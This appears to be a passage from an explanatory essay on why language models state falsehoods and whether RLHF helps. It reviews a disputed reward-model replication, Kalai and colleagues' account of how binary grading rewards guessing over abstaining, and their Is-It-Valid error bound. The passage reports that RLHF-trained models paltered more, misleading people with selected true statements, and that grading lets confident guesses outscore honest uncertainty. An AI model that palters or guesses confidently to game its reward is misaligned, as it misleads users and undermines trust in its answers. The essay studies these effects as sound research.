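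That version includes a reply from the original team, who stand by their claim. They argue that many companies can't afford to train on long texts, and that withholding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check a long article. The second argument is only partly convincing, because a rater with three minutes can at least search the passage for a quotation, while the reward model had no access to the passage.

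The dispute is relevant to the claim about RLHF because the form of the feedback mattered less than the information behind it. In the original experiment, a reward model trained on verdicts on single answers raised false approval about as much as one trained on preferences. In the replication, preferences were enough to improve accuracy once the reward model could check the answer against the passage. A policy can therefore become more accurate without the labels that Theorem 2.3 assumes.

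True-or-false labels can also miss some of the ways a trained model misleads people. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how often people made poor decisions after consulting an AI assistant in a marketplace. After RLHF, paltering (misleading someone with selected true statements) harmed their decisions more than before, while vague wording harmed them less. Labelling each statement wouldn't expose paltering, because every statement can be true. All of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence about the effects of the same training on much larger models.

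### How correct grading can reward guessing

A reward based on perfectly correct labels can still encourage false statements. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens when grading gives no credit for "I don't know". Their argument is about benchmarks, but the same arithmetic applies to a training reward. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing scores better than abstaining whenever p is above zero.

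Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60 and makes no errors. If it guesses, it scores 70 on average and makes 30 errors. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for abstaining, as in this example, and the tenth gives only partial credit.

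They propose that each question should state a confidence target t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. A guess then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. For t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives it as 2, apparently a slip). The model that guesses now scores 70 − 90 = −20, while the one that abstains still scores 60.

One objection is that developers can penalise false answers during training, however benchmarks score them. Kalai and colleagues reply that the resulting model would score worse on most leaderboards, which gives developers a reason not to do so. They also acknowledge that three categories of answer are too few, because errors differ in seriousness and a model can hedge or ask a question instead of abstaining. Giving the model a search engine doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still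 scores better than abstaining whenever the search fails.

Human raters won't necessarily correct this, because those who can't tell that a confident answer is false may well prefer it to "I don't know".

### From writing valid text to judging it

Kalai and colleagues also explain why a model makes errors before any feedback. They relate writing to the classification problem they call Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid texts from the training distribution, and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from a finite set E. Any language model can act as the classifier by accepting a text if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid texts, then

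err ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training distribution give to the accepted texts. Ordinary pretraining tends to keep δ small.

Suppose a model has no information about a person's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and the classifier rejects every date. It therefore misclassifies the valid half of the examples, or 50%. Since it accepts nothing, δ is 0, and the bound on the model's error rate is 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%. The actual rate, 364/365, is almost the same.

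Twice the misclassification rate equals the training probability of the rejected valid texts plus the share of errors that the classifier accepts. Each accepted error has a model probability above 1/|E|, so this share is at most the model's probability of producing an accepted error. The training probability of the rejected valid texts is at most the model's probability of producing a rejected text, plus δ. Valid texts contribute at most |V|/|E| to the model's probability of producing a rejected text, and the rest comes from errors. Adding these limits on the two terms gives the bound.

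A model can avoid all errors by always answering "I don't know". Such a model has a large δ if the training text usually gives an answer, so its lack of errors is consistent with the bound. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their bound applies to well-calibrated models, which pretraining tends to produce, and later training can change the calibration.

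The bound concerns a classifier that only has to recognise random errors, so a model that writes accurately can do well as this classifier and still fail to detect its own errors. Suppose a model answers birthday questions about 100 people and is certain of a wrong date for five of them. As a classifier, it misjudges only about 2.5% of the Is-It-Valid examples, because a random wrong date rarely matches one of its own mistakes. It still accepts all five wrong answers that it gives.

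### Where theory does support feedback

In the theory behind the detection theorems, Kleinberg and Mullainathan's algorithm learns to write only true statements without any labels, so the need for labels in detection can't by itself explain why feedback reduces errors. However, the algorithm may leave out much of what is true. A learner with true-or-false labels can eventually write any true statement without error, which is a better argument for labels than the one about detection. Karbasi and colleagues mention earlier work on this benefit of negative examples.

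The argument supports training on correctness labels from either experts or verifiers. It supports RLHF only to the extent that raters' preferences reveal which answers are false. The claim that human feedback makes models more reliable has some experimental support, including the rise from 49% to 72% in the replication, but the theorems don't explain that result. Neither the theorems nor these experiments show that human feedback is necessary. Wen and colleagues' programming policy became more accurate when its reward came from a full test suite, although people had to write the tests first.
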